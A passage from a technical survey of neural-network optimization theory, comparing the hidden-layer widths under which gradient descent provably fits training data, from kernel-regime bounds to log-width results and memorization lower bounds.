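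When the labels agree, a small change to the argument restores the guarantee, at least for gradient flow. The network gives equal inputs equal outputs, so their errors are equal throughout training. The error vector then never has a component along (1, −1), the direction in which the kernel is zero. Suppose that the kth distinct input occurs n_k times, and let K′ be the kernel of the distinct inputs alone. If D is the diagonal matrix of the counts n_k, the errors multiplied by √n_k shrink according to the matrix

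√D K′ √D.

Its smallest eigenvalue is at least that of K′, because every count is at least 1. The width bound nΛ³/λ0⁴ therefore holds with λ0 computed from the distinct inputs, and n and Λ computed from all inputs, including copies. Repeated inputs with consistent labels do not slow training.

In the example, the closest distinct inputs share one atom with the same sign and lie 60° apart. About 25 other pairs consist of an input and its negative. These pairs violate the assumption that no two inputs are parallel, but they make the ReLU kernel singular only if the vectors obtained by taking one input from each pair are linearly dependent, as in the hexagon earlier. That is unlikely for 25 pairs in 1,000 dimensions.

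Exact repeats quickly become rare as s grows. With s = 3 there are about 1.3 billion possible inputs, and a sample of 10,000 has a 4% chance of containing any repeat. But with s = 2 and non-negative coefficients, the expected number of identical pairs rises to 100.

If the coefficients vary in size, the sample contains near repeats instead of exact repeats, which can be worse. Suppose the two non-zero coefficients are Gaussian and each input is rescaled to length 1. In about 100 pairs of inputs, both inputs use the same two atoms, so they lie in the same plane at a random angle to each other. The smallest of these 100 angles is typically about π/100, or 1.8°. By the two-point formula, λ0 is then at most about 0.005, and 1/λ0⁴ is at least 1.6 × 10⁹. The two inputs in the closest pair now generally have different labels, so they cannot be merged.

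### Effective rank instead of dimension

The calculations of Λ have a common form. For inputs of length 1 from any distribution, let Σ be the average of xxᵀ, which is the covariance if the mean is zero. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to its trace, tr Σ = 1. Define the effective rank as

r = tr Σ/‖Σ‖.

It lies between 1, when all inputs are on one line through the origin, and d, when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Once n is large against r log d,

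Λ ≈ n‖Σ‖/tr Σ = n/r,

up to a constant factor. The effective rank thus takes the place of d in the bounds for isotropic data: the softplus width n²/d becomes n²/r, and the ReLU width n⁴/d³ becomes n⁴/r³. Random-sign codes with perpendicular atoms have r = d, and non-negative codes have r = d/s.

The effective rank also falls when some atoms appear more often than others. If the atoms are perpendicular, their signs are random, and atom i appears in a fraction q_i of the inputs, then the eigenvalues of Σ are q_i/s and the effective rank is s divided by the largest q_i. A single atom that appears in every input therefore reduces the effective rank to s, whatever the dimension. For s = 10, such an atom alone raises Λ from about 10 to about 1,000.

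Gradually declining eigenvalues can do as much damage as one dominant direction. Suppose the jth eigenvalue of Σ is proportional to j^(−a), and the inputs are Gaussian with an average squared length of 1. The table again uses n = 10,000 and d = 1,000. Its last column gives the root-mean-square inner product of two independent inputs, which is √tr(Σ²).

| Exponent a | Effective rank | Λ ≈ n/r | nΛ | nΛ³ | Typical inner product |
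|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 62 | 160 | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6,100 | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 0.63 |

Rescaling every input to length 1 would change these numbers, most of all in the last row, but not their order of magnitude.

At a = ½, a typical pair of inputs is nearly as close to perpendicular as in the isotropic case, yet the width required by the ReLU bound is about 4,000 times larger. The leading direction holds only 1.6% of the squared length, but this is 16 times its share in the isotropic case, and the required width grows with the cube of that ratio.

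Whether extra dimensions help also depends on the exponent a. Increasing the dimension from 1,000 to a million multiplies the effective rank by about 32 for a = ½, but by only about 1.9 for a = 1. For a = 2 the increase makes practically no difference, because the sum of the eigenvalues has already converged. The bounds then grow as n² and n⁴ regardless of the input dimension.

Like Λ, the effective rank does not determine λ0. The inputs in the example with repeated points have an effective rank of 1,000, yet λ0 = 0. For the steepest power law in the table, λ0 falls along with the effective rank because typical inputs are close enough to each other to lower it.

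### Data with a nonzero mean

Non-negative codes have a large Λ because their mean is not zero. The average inner product over all pairs of inputs, c, equals the squared length of their mean, so the earlier bound Λ ≥ cn applies to any data with a nonzero mean. The effective rank is therefore at most about 1/c in any dimension.

Subtracting the mean from every input removes this contribution. For the non-negative codes with s = 10 and d = 1,000, the mean has squared length s/d = 0.01, only 1% of the average squared length of the inputs. Removing it still lowers Λ from 100 to the isotropic level and reduces the bound nΛ³ by a factor of about 200. Appending a constant coordinate afterwards, as a bias, raises Λ again, though a small constant raises it less than a constant of size 1.

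Centring does nothing about a power-law decline around the mean, and it cannot separate repeated points.

### Networks that learn the atoms

In the kernel regime, the dictionary affects the required width only through quantities such as Λ and λ0. If the weights can move far from their initial values, hidden units may align with individual atoms, and it is then natural to compare the width with the number of atoms rather than the number of training points.

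An earlier paper by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders* (2019), analyses a ReLU or thresholding autoencoder with exactly one hidden unit per atom and a decoder that reuses the encoder's weights. For both signed and non-negative codes, it proves that gradient descent converges at a geometric rate to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. The central step shows that the hidden units active on an input are those of the atoms it contains. The width is p, with no factor for n or λ0, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and initial weights within a distance of order 1/log d of each true atom. A separate spectral algorithm can supply such a start for signed codes. The paper leaves open whether a random start works.

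Extra units may make a random start more reliable. In *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*, Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2020) fitted dictionaries with more atoms than the true one to data with non-negative codes, alternating between estimating the codes and improving the atoms. The larger dictionaries recovered more of the true atoms, and most of the extra atoms ended up unused or as near-duplicates. Buhai and colleagues doubt that the improvement comes mainly from having more random starting points, and so a better chance that one lies near each true atom, because the assignment of learned atoms to true ones kept changing until late in training.

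*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that gradient descent from random initial weights trains a two-layer ReLU network to nearly perfect accuracy on new inputs, using polynomially many examples and steps. Each input is a sum of perpendicular atoms multiplied by symmetric random coefficients, roughly k of them non-zero, where k can be as large as d^0.499 and d is the input dimension. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of these coefficients. Each squared coefficient has a mean of order 1/d, so apart from added noise the covariance is of the same order as for isotropic data. Most hidden units' weight vectors end up almost perpendicular to their initial values, so training is far outside the kernel regime.

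Allen-Zhu and Li note that the network's tangent kernel, and even a linear classifier, can easily classify this data accurately, so accuracy does not require leaving the kernel regime. Neither the tangent kernel nor the normally trained network withstands small adversarial perturbations of the inputs, but the network does after further training on perturbed examples. The normally trained units contain the useful atoms plus a small mixture of all the others, which the further training removes.

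Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, give an explicit width for a task in which fixed features fail. Each of p perpendicular atoms is present or absent. The label depends on how many of k relevant atoms are present. For example, it may be +1 when that number is odd. The other atoms are background, and each appears independently with probability q ≤ ½. Shi and colleagues centre the data before training, which matters for the spectrum because without centring the background alone would have an effective rank of only about 1/q.

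Their network has 2m hidden units, which start in cancelling pairs, and a ReLU capped at 1. With suitable settings for the training, gradient descent brings the average loss, and with it the classification error, below ε if

m ≥ max(C·k¹²/ε^(3/2), p)

and m is at most polynomial in p. Each relevant atom must be correlated with the label, k must be at least of order log² p, and q at least of order k²/p. The number of training points does not appear because the analysis uses the exact gradient over the whole data distribution. In the proof, the hidden units first pick up a rough version of the relevant atoms, then sharpen it, and only afterwards does the output layer learn an accurate classifier.

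For comparison, consider a linear model on N features chosen before seeing the data, with values between −1 and 1 and a weight vector of length at most B. For odd k between 3 and p/16, excluding 3, Shi and colleagues show that some distribution in their family forces a loss of at least

q(1 − √(2N)·B/2^k).

Lowering this bound to q/2 requires at least 2^(2k−3)/B² features. For B = 1 and ignoring constants, that number exceeds k¹² when k > 31. This result applies to random features with a trained output layer. It doesn't contradict the kernel-regime guarantees, which concern only the training points.

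The advantage depends on both the data and the training method. If all atoms, including the relevant ones, appear independently with probability ½, an odd-even label is uncorrelated with every single atom. Shi and colleagues prove that, in this case, no polynomial-time algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages can do even slightly better than guessing. A width of order k¹² is enough in the structured case because training can use the correlation between single atoms and labels to move the hidden units in a useful direction. Arbitrary labels do not guarantee such a correlation, so the k¹² result does not cover them, whereas the bounds in terms of Λ and λ0 do.

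## Guarantees that need far less width

Some training guarantees require only about log n hidden units, and others hold at any width, because they assume more about the data or require less of the fit. Several require at least as many input dimensions as data points, others require labels that follow from the inputs by a clear enough rule, and one leaves a small fraction of the labels unfitted.

### At least as many dimensions as points

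If the n inputs are linearly independent, which is possible only for n ≤ d, the smallest singular value σ_min(X) of the data matrix X is positive. A linear model can then fit any labels, but gradient descent on a network could still get stuck.

Hidden unit r contributes v_r² D_r XXᵀ D_r to the tangent kernel K, where D_r is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(w_r·x_i). Since XXᵀ has no eigenvalue below σ_min²(X),

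λ_min(K) ≥ σ_min²(X) × min_i Σ_r v_r² φ′(w_r·x_i)².

This inequality holds however far the weights are from their initial values. For a ReLU network, the sum adds up v_r² over the units active on input i. Training can therefore stall at a positive loss only if some input has no active unit. The proofs for n ≤ d differ mainly in how they rule this out.

### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Dana and colleagues rule it out for ReLU networks with about log n units. They write the network as

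f(x) = (1/m) Σ_r a_r φ(w_r·x)

and train both layers by gradient flow. Each output weight a_r starts at least as large in absolute value as the length of w_r. The flow keeps a_r² − ‖w_r‖² constant, so a_r never changes sign. For inputs of length 1, the data must satisfy

‖XXᵀ − I‖ < (1/√n) × (min |y_i| / max |y_i|).

The left side is zero when the inputs are perpendicular and grows as they become more correlated. The labels can take any nonzero values. If m ≥ 4 log(n/δ), the loss converges to zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

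The proof begins with the random initial weights. A unit r is useful for input i if it is active on x_i and a_r has the same sign as y_i. Each unit is useful for a given input with probability ¼, so none of the m units is useful for it with probability (3/4)^m. The chance that any of the n inputs lacks a useful unit is at most n(3/4)^m, which is below δ once m ≥ 3.5 log(n/δ).

Next, no input can lose its last useful unit during training. Take an input with a positive label. While f(x_i) is positive, some useful unit must be active, because only useful units contribute positive amounts. If f(x_i) is zero or negative, the error e_i is at least y_i, and input i pulls its useful units towards stronger activation with a force proportional to e_i. The other inputs can pull the opposite way, but on the same scale their combined force is at most ‖XXᵀ − I‖‖e‖. The error vector e never grows, so input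 i wins whenever

‖XXᵀ − I‖ × ‖e(0)‖ < min |y_i|.

The condition on the data follows from this if ‖e(0)‖ is at most √n max |y_i|, which holds when the initial outputs are zero. The proof uses this bound without listing it as an assumption. Dana and colleagues state the theorem for any scale of initial weights, but large initial outputs would require inputs even closer to perpendicular.

The last step turns active units into a falling loss. Let L be the squared loss averaged over the examples, and let μ(t) = −L′(t)/L(t) be its relative rate of decrease. The kernel inequality gives, in the time scale of the paper,

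μ(t) ≥ (2/n)(1 − ‖XXᵀ − I‖) × min_i (1/m) Σ_r a_r²,

where the sum runs over the units active on input i. Each a_r² stays above the constant a_r² − ‖w_r‖², so μ(t) has a positive lower bound and the loss decays exponentially. A lower bound on the squared gradient in proportion to the loss is called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Here it only has to hold along the path that training takes, and the weights may travel far outside the kernel regime.

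When the inputs are exactly perpendicular, on the order of log n units are also necessary, because a unit that is inactive on an input stays inactive on it. The network therefore never fits an input that has no useful unit at the start. Dana and colleagues give a minimum of 3 log(n/δ) − 2 units, but their proof reverses an inequality. Correcting it gives about log₂(n/δ), or 1.44 log(n/δ).

### How many dimensions this takes

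For random inputs with mean zero, equal variance in all directions and light tails, Dana and colleagues prove that the condition holds with probability at least 1 − ε if

d ≥ C(n² + n log(1/ε)).

The input dimension d must grow as n² because ‖XXᵀ − I‖ has to be below 1/√n, and by the formula for Λ it is about 2√(n/d) on isotropic data. With labels ±1, d must be slightly more than 4n². The table uses this estimate and a failure probability of 5% for the initial weights.

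| Data points | Dimension needed | Width | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,000 | 31 | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 40 | 160 million |
| 10,000 | 400 million | 49 | 20 billion |

The width is tiny, but the network has more than 100n² weights because each unit has d of them. For the same data, the kernel-regime bounds require a width of order n. If the largest label is ten times the smallest, the required dimension rises by a factor of 100.

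Data with a nonzero mean rarely qualify. If every pair of inputs has the same positive inner product c, then ‖XXᵀ − I‖ = (n − 1)c, and c must be below about n^(−3/2), which is 0.00003 for a thousand points. A constant coordinate that serves as a bias must be correspondingly small. Exactly opposite inputs are allowed, because no unit is active on both. The proof therefore also covers the 2d points formed by an orthogonal basis in d dimensions and its negatives, but it fails if the pairs are only nearly opposite.

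Training can also fail when the initial weights do not meet the required condition. Dana and colleagues construct an example with two hidden units and two perpendicular inputs whose labels have opposite signs, in which the output weights start much smaller than the hidden weights. Both output weights become positive, both hidden units then switch off on the input with the negative label, and the loss never reaches zero. PyTorch's default initial weights do not meet the condition.

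### How fast the loss falls

The guaranteed long-run rate μ is of order 1/n, but only because the loss is averaged over the examples.

Training can be faster when the inputs are perpendicular. A unit that has to fit k inputs on its own must grow until a_r² is of order m√k, which raises the rate to order √k/n. Dana and colleagues prove that the long-run rate can take any order between 1/n and 1/√n, depending on how the units divide up the inputs at the start. They conjecture that with about log n units, the rate is almost always of order 1/√n. This is plausible because each of so few units must fit a large share of the data. They trained 500 networks on between 1,000 and 2,000 perpendicular inputs in 2,000 dimensions, and the measured rates fell roughly as 1/√n, although a twofold range of n is narrow for measuring an exponent.

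The rate is only of order 1/n at the start of training, so it has to rise later. Dana and colleagues calculate this increase for a special initialization in which each unit is active on its own group of inputs. When n is very large, the loss falls in sudden drops, one for each group, in order from the largest labels to the smallest. Each drop's share of the total training time shrinks only as 1/log n.

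### Experiments in 100 dimensions

Dana and colleagues also tested how far beyond the theorem's condition training still succeeds. In 100 dimensions, the condition allows only about four random points. They trained ReLU networks on 2,500 to 3,500 random points, with 25 runs for each sample size. Their width formula gives 38 or 39 hidden units at these sizes.

Nearly all runs with up to 2,900 points converged, and almost none with 3,100 or more did. A network with 39 units has 3,900 hidden weights, so training started to fail when there were about three quarters as many points as weights. In further runs, this threshold number of points grew in proportion to d when the width was fixed. When d was fixed, it grew more slowly than the width. Dana and colleagues conclude that a proof for n proportional to d, instead of √d, seems feasible.

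The runs beyond the threshold ended with about 0.6% of their initial loss. Dana and colleagues equate this with missing a single example, but one example in 3,000 accounts for only about 0.03% of the loss, so 0.6% is closer to missing 18 examples. Some of these runs might also have succeeded with more time. The formula for perpendicular inputs set the training time, which was only about 1,500 steps for 3,000 points.

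### Independent inputs that are not nearly perpendicular

He (2022), in *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets*, replaced near-perpendicularity with a weaker condition on σ_min(X). It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/log n. Random isotropic inputs meet this condition if d exceeds n by a constant factor, but not if d = n, where σ_min(X) is of order 1/n. For a ReLU network with a trained first layer, the theorem requires a width of order

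n³ log³(n/δ) / (λ*³ sin θ* σ_min⁴(X)).

Here λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix whose (i, j) entry is the probability that a random unit is active on both input i and input j, and θ* is the smallest angle between any input and another input or its negative.

He presents this as an improvement on earlier widths, including Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's, but the comparison relies on the weak estimate λ0 ≥ Δ/(100n²). For perpendicular inputs, the earlier width nΛ³/λ0⁴ is 16n, while He's formula gives 64n³ log³(n/δ). When the inputs share a common direction, so that Λ is of order n while σ_min(X) stays constant, He's formula grows as n³, up to logarithms, and the earlier width grows as n⁴.

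The kernel inequality above leads to a much smaller width, at least for gradient flow. With output weights ±1/√m, about half of the units are active on each input at the start. As long as at least a quarter stay active on every input, λ_min(K) is at least σ_min²(X)/4, and the exchange between error and distance limits the squared total movement of the weights to order n/σ_min²(X). By the earlier count of switches, turning off a quarter of the units on a single input takes a squared movement of order m. The units therefore stay active if

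m ≥ C·n/σ_min²(X),

plus order log n units for the start. Λ does not appear. For a thousand inputs with 60° between every pair, n/σ_min²(X) is 2,000, compared with 10¹³ for nΛ³/λ0⁴.

### Fixed width with smooth activations

If an activation has a positive slope everywhere, no unit has a zero derivative at any input. This is why Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result for slopes of at least some γ > 0 needs no minimum width. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2022) extended this to deep networks and to activations whose slope is positive but can approach zero, such as tanh. The inputs must be linearly independent, but the labels can be arbitrary, and the depth and all the widths can stay fixed as n grows.

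In exchange, the theorem prescribes the initial weights. The first layer's weights and all biases start at zero, the weights between hidden layers are positive, and the output weights are positive and large. The activation function must be zero at zero, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant. The positive weights prevent the contributions of different paths through the network from cancelling in the gradient.

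The proof is another version of the exchange between error and distance. Suppose that the squared gradient is at least α times the loss everywhere within a distance r of the start. Chatterjee shows that gradient flow then reaches zero loss inside this ball if

4 × (initial loss) < r²α.

The initial outputs are zero, so the initial loss depends only on the labels. Multiplying the output weights by a factor s multiplies α by about s², so large enough output weights always satisfy the condition. The weights then have to move only a short distance, as in lazy training, but this is due to the scale of the output weights instead of the width.

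Chatterjee's formula requires an output weight of about 470 for a single softplus unit, shifted to output 0 at input 0, to fit 1,000 perpendicular inputs with labels ±1. With 100 units, it requires about 49 for each. Larger output weights require smaller gradient descent steps.

For standard Gaussian initial weights, the theorem guarantees success only with a positive probability that can be tiny. In a two-layer network with five hidden units and LeCun's initialisation, the guaranteed probability is below 10⁻²⁷. Chatterjee also trained small networks with two hidden layers of five or ten units each. The loss fell steadily from the prescribed initial weights, but networks with five units per layer and standard Gaussian weights did not consistently reach zero error.

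### Classification with a margin

When the labels are ±1 and only the sign of the output matters, the required width can be logarithmic in n without any condition on d. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved this for ReLU networks with a trained first layer and the logistic loss. They assume a positive margin γ in the feature space of the kernel, the quantity in the earlier bound log(n)/γ². Formally, there is a rule assigning to each initial weight vector w a direction of movement v(w), of length at most 1, such that

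y_i E[v(w)·x_i; w active on x_i] ≥ γ

for every training point, where w is a vector of standard normal numbers. For a target loss ε, the theorem requires

m ≥ (65,536/γ⁸) × (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε))².

The required width grows only logarithmically with the sample size n because moving every unit along its direction v(w) improves all the outputs at once. A total movement of ρ raises each y_i f(x_i) by about ργ, and the logistic loss falls exponentially as y_i f(x_i) grows. So a movement of order log(1/ε)/γ, plus a little more to overcome the random initial outputs, is enough for any number of points, whereas the bound on the distance for the squared loss grew as √n. The factor of log n in the width arises because the average over the m units must be close to the average over all w for every point simultaneously.

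With γ = 0.1 and δ = ε = 0.01, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁴ units for 1,000 points and only 23% more for a million points. Most of this width is needed to limit the number of units that switch. Munteanu and colleagues need a smaller width because their cancelling pairs remove this requirement and leave only the averaging step.

The theorem can also guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. A misclassified point adds at least (log 2)/n to the average loss, so setting ε just below this value is enough. The width remains polylogarithmic in n, meaning at most a power of log n, while the number of steps grows in proportion to n, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky also bound the error on new data. If the whole data distribution has margin γ, then 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples are enough for an error rate of ε, again up to logarithmic factors.

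One example is a problem that no linear classifier can solve. Exactly one of the first two coordinates is non-zero, the label depends on which one it is, and the other coordinates are random noise. The margin γ is at least 1/(60d). A sample can contain up to 2^d distinct inputs, so 1/γ can be as small as order log n. The constants are still large. In 20 dimensions, the proven margin is 1/1,200, so 1/γ² is about 1.4 million and 1/γ⁸ is about 4 × 10²⁴.

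*How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to deep networks. Under similar assumptions, a width polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε is enough for both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, and the guarantee again covers new data.

A stronger assumption on the inputs can replace the margin in the kernel's feature space. *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2022) considers two classes of equal size, where the inner product of two inputs is nonnegative if they share a class and nonpositive otherwise. Under a further technical condition, order log(n/δ) units suffice for gradient descent to drive the logistic loss to zero, with a step size that grows as the loss falls. For the squared loss, the paper proves only that the loss drops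 by a constant amount early in training.

A linear classifier can separate any such data, because the sum of all y_i x_i has a positive inner product with every y_i x_i. Wang and Ma note that non-negative images meet the condition on inner products if one multiplies the images of one class by −1. This requires the labels, so it is not possible for new images.

### Random labels

If the labels are random, the margin depends on n. The average of y_i E[v(w)·x_i; w active on x_i] over the training points cannot exceed the average length of

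(1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the inputs on which w is active. About half of the inputs contribute, with random signs, so this length is typically about √(n/2)/n. For random labels, γ is therefore at most about 1/√(2n). (Ji and Telgarsky give 1/√(20n), with probability 0.9. That constant is too small, since perpendicular inputs have a margin of about 1/√(2n) for any labels.)

The width bounds then grow polynomially with the sample size again. For random labels, log(n)/γ² is at least about 2n log n, and 1/γ⁸ is at least about 16n⁴. The input dimension affects the width through the earlier lower bound γ ≥ λ0/√(nΛ), which is of order √d/n for isotropic inputs with n ≥ d. Up to logarithms, the width log(n)/γ² is therefore between order n and order n²/d when n ≥ d, and of order n when n ≤ d.

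Amit Daniely's *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) goes below this range by not requiring a complete fit. According to Munteanu and colleagues, it shows that about n/d hidden units, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise all but a fraction ε of n random ±1 labels. The inputs are uniform on the sphere in d dimensions, and the network is trained by stochastic gradient descent with units that start in cancelling pairs. For 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, n/d is 10, which is also the width that counting parameters suggests, but if ε is 1%, up to 100 labels may remain wrong. Daniely obtained similar results for random corners of a cube and for random vectors from an orthonormal basis.

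A rough calculation suggests that the extra factor of d comes from the size of the products v(w)·x_i. The step that sets the width log(n)/γ² allows each product to be as large as 1, but for random inputs its typical size is only about 1/√d. An average over log(n)/(dγ²) units should therefore be accurate enough. If γ is of order 1/√n, this width is (n/d) log n.

Munteanu and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Mikulincer that needs about n/d units for any well-spread inputs. It uses complex-valued weights and a training procedure other than gradient descent, so the result does not show that gradient descent succeeds at that width.

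## What width is necessary: lower bounds and experiments

To fit arbitrary real labels, a two-layer ReLU network needs at least n/d hidden units on every data set, and about n on the worst ones. For 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, n/d is 10, while the width at which the ReLU bound guarantees successful training, nΛ³/λ0⁴, is about 27 billion even without its constant. In experiments on random data, gradient descent succeeds at widths close to n/d.

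### Counting parameters

When the inputs and output weights are fixed, each of the network's n outputs is a linear function of the md hidden weights as long as the same units stay active on the same inputs. The output vectors the network can produce with any one pattern of active units therefore form a set of dimension at most md. There are only finitely many patterns, so if md < n, then for almost every label vector the network cannot fit the labels exactly, and its smallest possible loss is positive.

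Training the output weights as well does not change the lower bound on width for a ReLU network. Multiplying w_r by a positive number and dividing v_r by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so we can assume that every output weight is +1 or −1. This leaves md adjustable weights and a finite choice of signs, so the width must satisfy m ≥ n/d, or m ≥ n/(d + 1) if the units have biases. If the inputs span only k dimensions, the weight components outside that span have no effect, and the requirement rises to m ≥ n/k.

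Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, showed that 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLU units with biases can fit any real labels if the inputs are in general position. This means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Their construction takes d inputs at a time and passes a hyperplane through them. Four units can produce a function that equals v·x in a thin slab around the hyperplane and zero outside it. If the slab contains no other inputs, v can be chosen to give the d inputs the right labels by solving d linear equations in d unknowns. (If the hyperplane passes through the origin, the function in the slab also needs a constant term.) In the example, this takes 40 units.

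Such a network has very large weights, because the slabs must be thin enough to exclude all the other inputs. Bubeck and colleagues measure this by the total weight, which is the sum over all units of |v_r| times the length of w_r with its bias appended. For random inputs and labels ±1, the total weight is at least of order n²/√d, or about 3 million in the example. They also construct a network whose total weight is of order √n, or 100, which is the smallest possible order up to logarithms. It has about n/(dε) units, again up to logarithms, and fits the labels only approximately, with an error controlled by ε. The finished network is an ordinary ReLU network. Complex numbers appear only in its derivation, although Munteanu and colleagues describe the network as having complex weights.

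### Points on a line

The assumption of general position excludes the data sets that need the most width. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, place n inputs at equal distances along a line, with labels that alternate between −1 and +1. Along the line, the output of a ReLU unit has at most one kink, so the output of a network with m units consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces. To match the labels, the output must rise somewhere between the first two points, fall somewhere between the next two, and so on. This takes at least n − 1 pieces, so

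m ≥ n − 2.

The argument uses only the signs of the labels, so it applies to classification too. The required width does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, so ten thousand such points in 1,000 dimensions need 9,998 units instead of 10.

The example also fits the convention that inputs have length 1. If we append a constant coordinate of 1 to each point and rescale the resulting vectors to length 1, they lie on an arc of a circle. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) for positive c, so rescaling does not change the sign of any output.

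This is almost the worst possible case, because n units with biases can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for every activation that is not a polynomial. As a single unit's weights and bias vary, its output vectors on the n inputs span all n dimensions, so we can choose n units whose output vectors form a basis and solve for the output weights.

A little noise would put the points on the line into general position, and 4⌈n/d⌉ units could then fit them in principle, but the network would have to be very steep. Suppose the noise moves each point by at most σ and the network fits the labels at the noisy points. If the network's slope were below 1/σ everywhere, its values at the original points would differ from the labels by less than 1, so their signs would still alternate, which requires at least n − 2 units. A narrower network must therefore have a slope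 of at least 1/σ somewhere. With neighbouring points 1 apart and σ = 0.001, that slope is at least 1,000, even though neighbouring labels differ by only 2.

For real images, the requirement may be closer to n/d. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, with 3,072 values per image. Yun and colleagues calculate that 106 hidden units are enough to classify all of them if the images are in general position.

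### Deeper networks and more precise weights

A second hidden layer greatly reduces the width needed for the worst data sets. Yun and colleagues prove that two hidden layers with about 2√n ReLU units each can fit any n distinct inputs with labels between −1 and 1. Layers of widths m₁ and m₂ can fit n points on a line with alternating labels only if 2m₁m₂ + m₂ + 2 ≥ n, so the order √n cannot be improved. The number of weights between the two layers is still of order n.

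Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) needed far fewer parameters in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*. Their network is only 12 units wide and has about √n layers and √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. It can fit any labels from a finite set if the inputs are separated and their dimension is at most of order √n. They also cite Sontag's result that, without a condition such as separation, some sets of n inputs require order n parameters.

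The counting argument above does not rule out their network, because it applies to arbitrary real labels. A list of n yes-or-no labels contains only n bits, which √n weights can hold if each has √n binary digits. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and divides them into about √n groups. For each group, it packs the positions and labels of the inputs into the digits of two whole numbers, and later layers read these digits out one by one. Vardi and colleagues show that this precision is necessary, since a network with n^(1−a) parameters, for any a between 0 and ½, needs about n^a bits per weight. At a fixed precision, the number of parameters needed is again of order n, up to logarithmic factors.

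*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that networks ranging from wide to deep can memorize n separated inputs in a fixed dimension if the product of width and depth is of order √n, up to logarithms. The paper leaves open whether gradient descent can find such networks.

### Existing weights and weights that training finds

Most of the small widths above come from constructions that choose the weights directly. The table compares them with results about training.

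| Result | Size | Inputs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, slabs | 4⌈n/d⌉ units | general position | fitting weights exist |
| Yun and colleagues, two hidden layers | about 2√n units per layer | distinct | fitting weights exist |
| Vardi and colleagues | about √n parameters | separated | fitting weights exist |
| Bubeck and colleagues, random units | order (Λ/λ0) log(1/ε) units | λ0 > 0 | adding units one pair at a time reduces the squared error to a fraction ε |
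| Daniely | about n/d units | random | stochastic gradient descent fits most random ±1 labels |
| Dana and colleagues | order log n units | nearly perpendicular | gradient flow fits all labels |

The construction with random units is close to gradient descent in the kernel regime. At each step, it draws a random vector w and computes

v = Σ e_i x_i,

where e_i is the current error on input i and the sum runs over the inputs on which w is active. A pair of ReLU units can produce v·x on those inputs and zero on the others. The inner product of the new outputs with the errors is ‖v‖², which averages at least λ0‖e‖². By the definition of Λ, the squared length of the new outputs is at most Λ‖v‖². Adding the pair with a factor of 1/Λ therefore changes the squared error by at most

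−2‖v‖²/Λ + ‖v‖²/Λ = −‖v‖²/Λ,

and so shrinks it on average by a factor of 1 − λ0/Λ. After (Λ/λ0) log(1/ε) pairs, the expected squared error is at most a fraction ε of its initial value. (Bubeck and colleagues state the result with a lower bound in place of λ0.) For the 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, with Λ ≈ 17.3 and λ0 ≈ 0.21, about 760 units reduce the expected squared error to 1%.

Yun and colleagues also prove a result about stochastic gradient descent that holds at any width. If training starts within a small distance r of weights that fit the data, it quickly reduces the loss from order r² to order r⁴ while staying within 2r of them. The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that, or how training could get so close from random initial weights.

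Gradient flow can also fail even when some choice of weights would fit the data. Dana and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Boursier and Flammarion showing that this can happen when the inputs are highly correlated. The hidden units turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network never fits the data.

### The width needed to stay in the kernel regime

Training can succeed even if the kernel changes a lot, so the kernel regime may require more width than successful training does. Munteanu and colleagues give an example in which the kernel regime does require more width. They space n points evenly around the unit circle, where n is a multiple of 4, and alternate the labels between −1 and +1.

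They prove that every two-layer ReLU network without biases needs at least n/6 − 2 units to classify these points correctly. A slightly different count improves this to n/2. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a line through the origin, so m units divide the circle into at most 2m arcs. On each arc the network is linear and its output changes sign at most once. Since the labels change sign n times around the circle, m must be at least n/2.

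In the kernel regime, the network behaves like its linearisation at the random initial weights, where the pattern of active units is fixed. If each unit is active on all or none of four neighbouring points, the linearised network is a linear function on those points, and its sign cannot alternate. To fit alternating labels, at least one unit's boundary must therefore pass between the four points. A random unit's boundary does so with probability 6/n.

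The same must hold for every group of four around the circle. Covering all the groups with random units is a coupon collector's problem. It takes order n log n units because the last few groups need a disproportionate number of draws. For n = 1,000, it takes about 900 random units on average to give every group a boundary, whereas the minimum for any network is 500.

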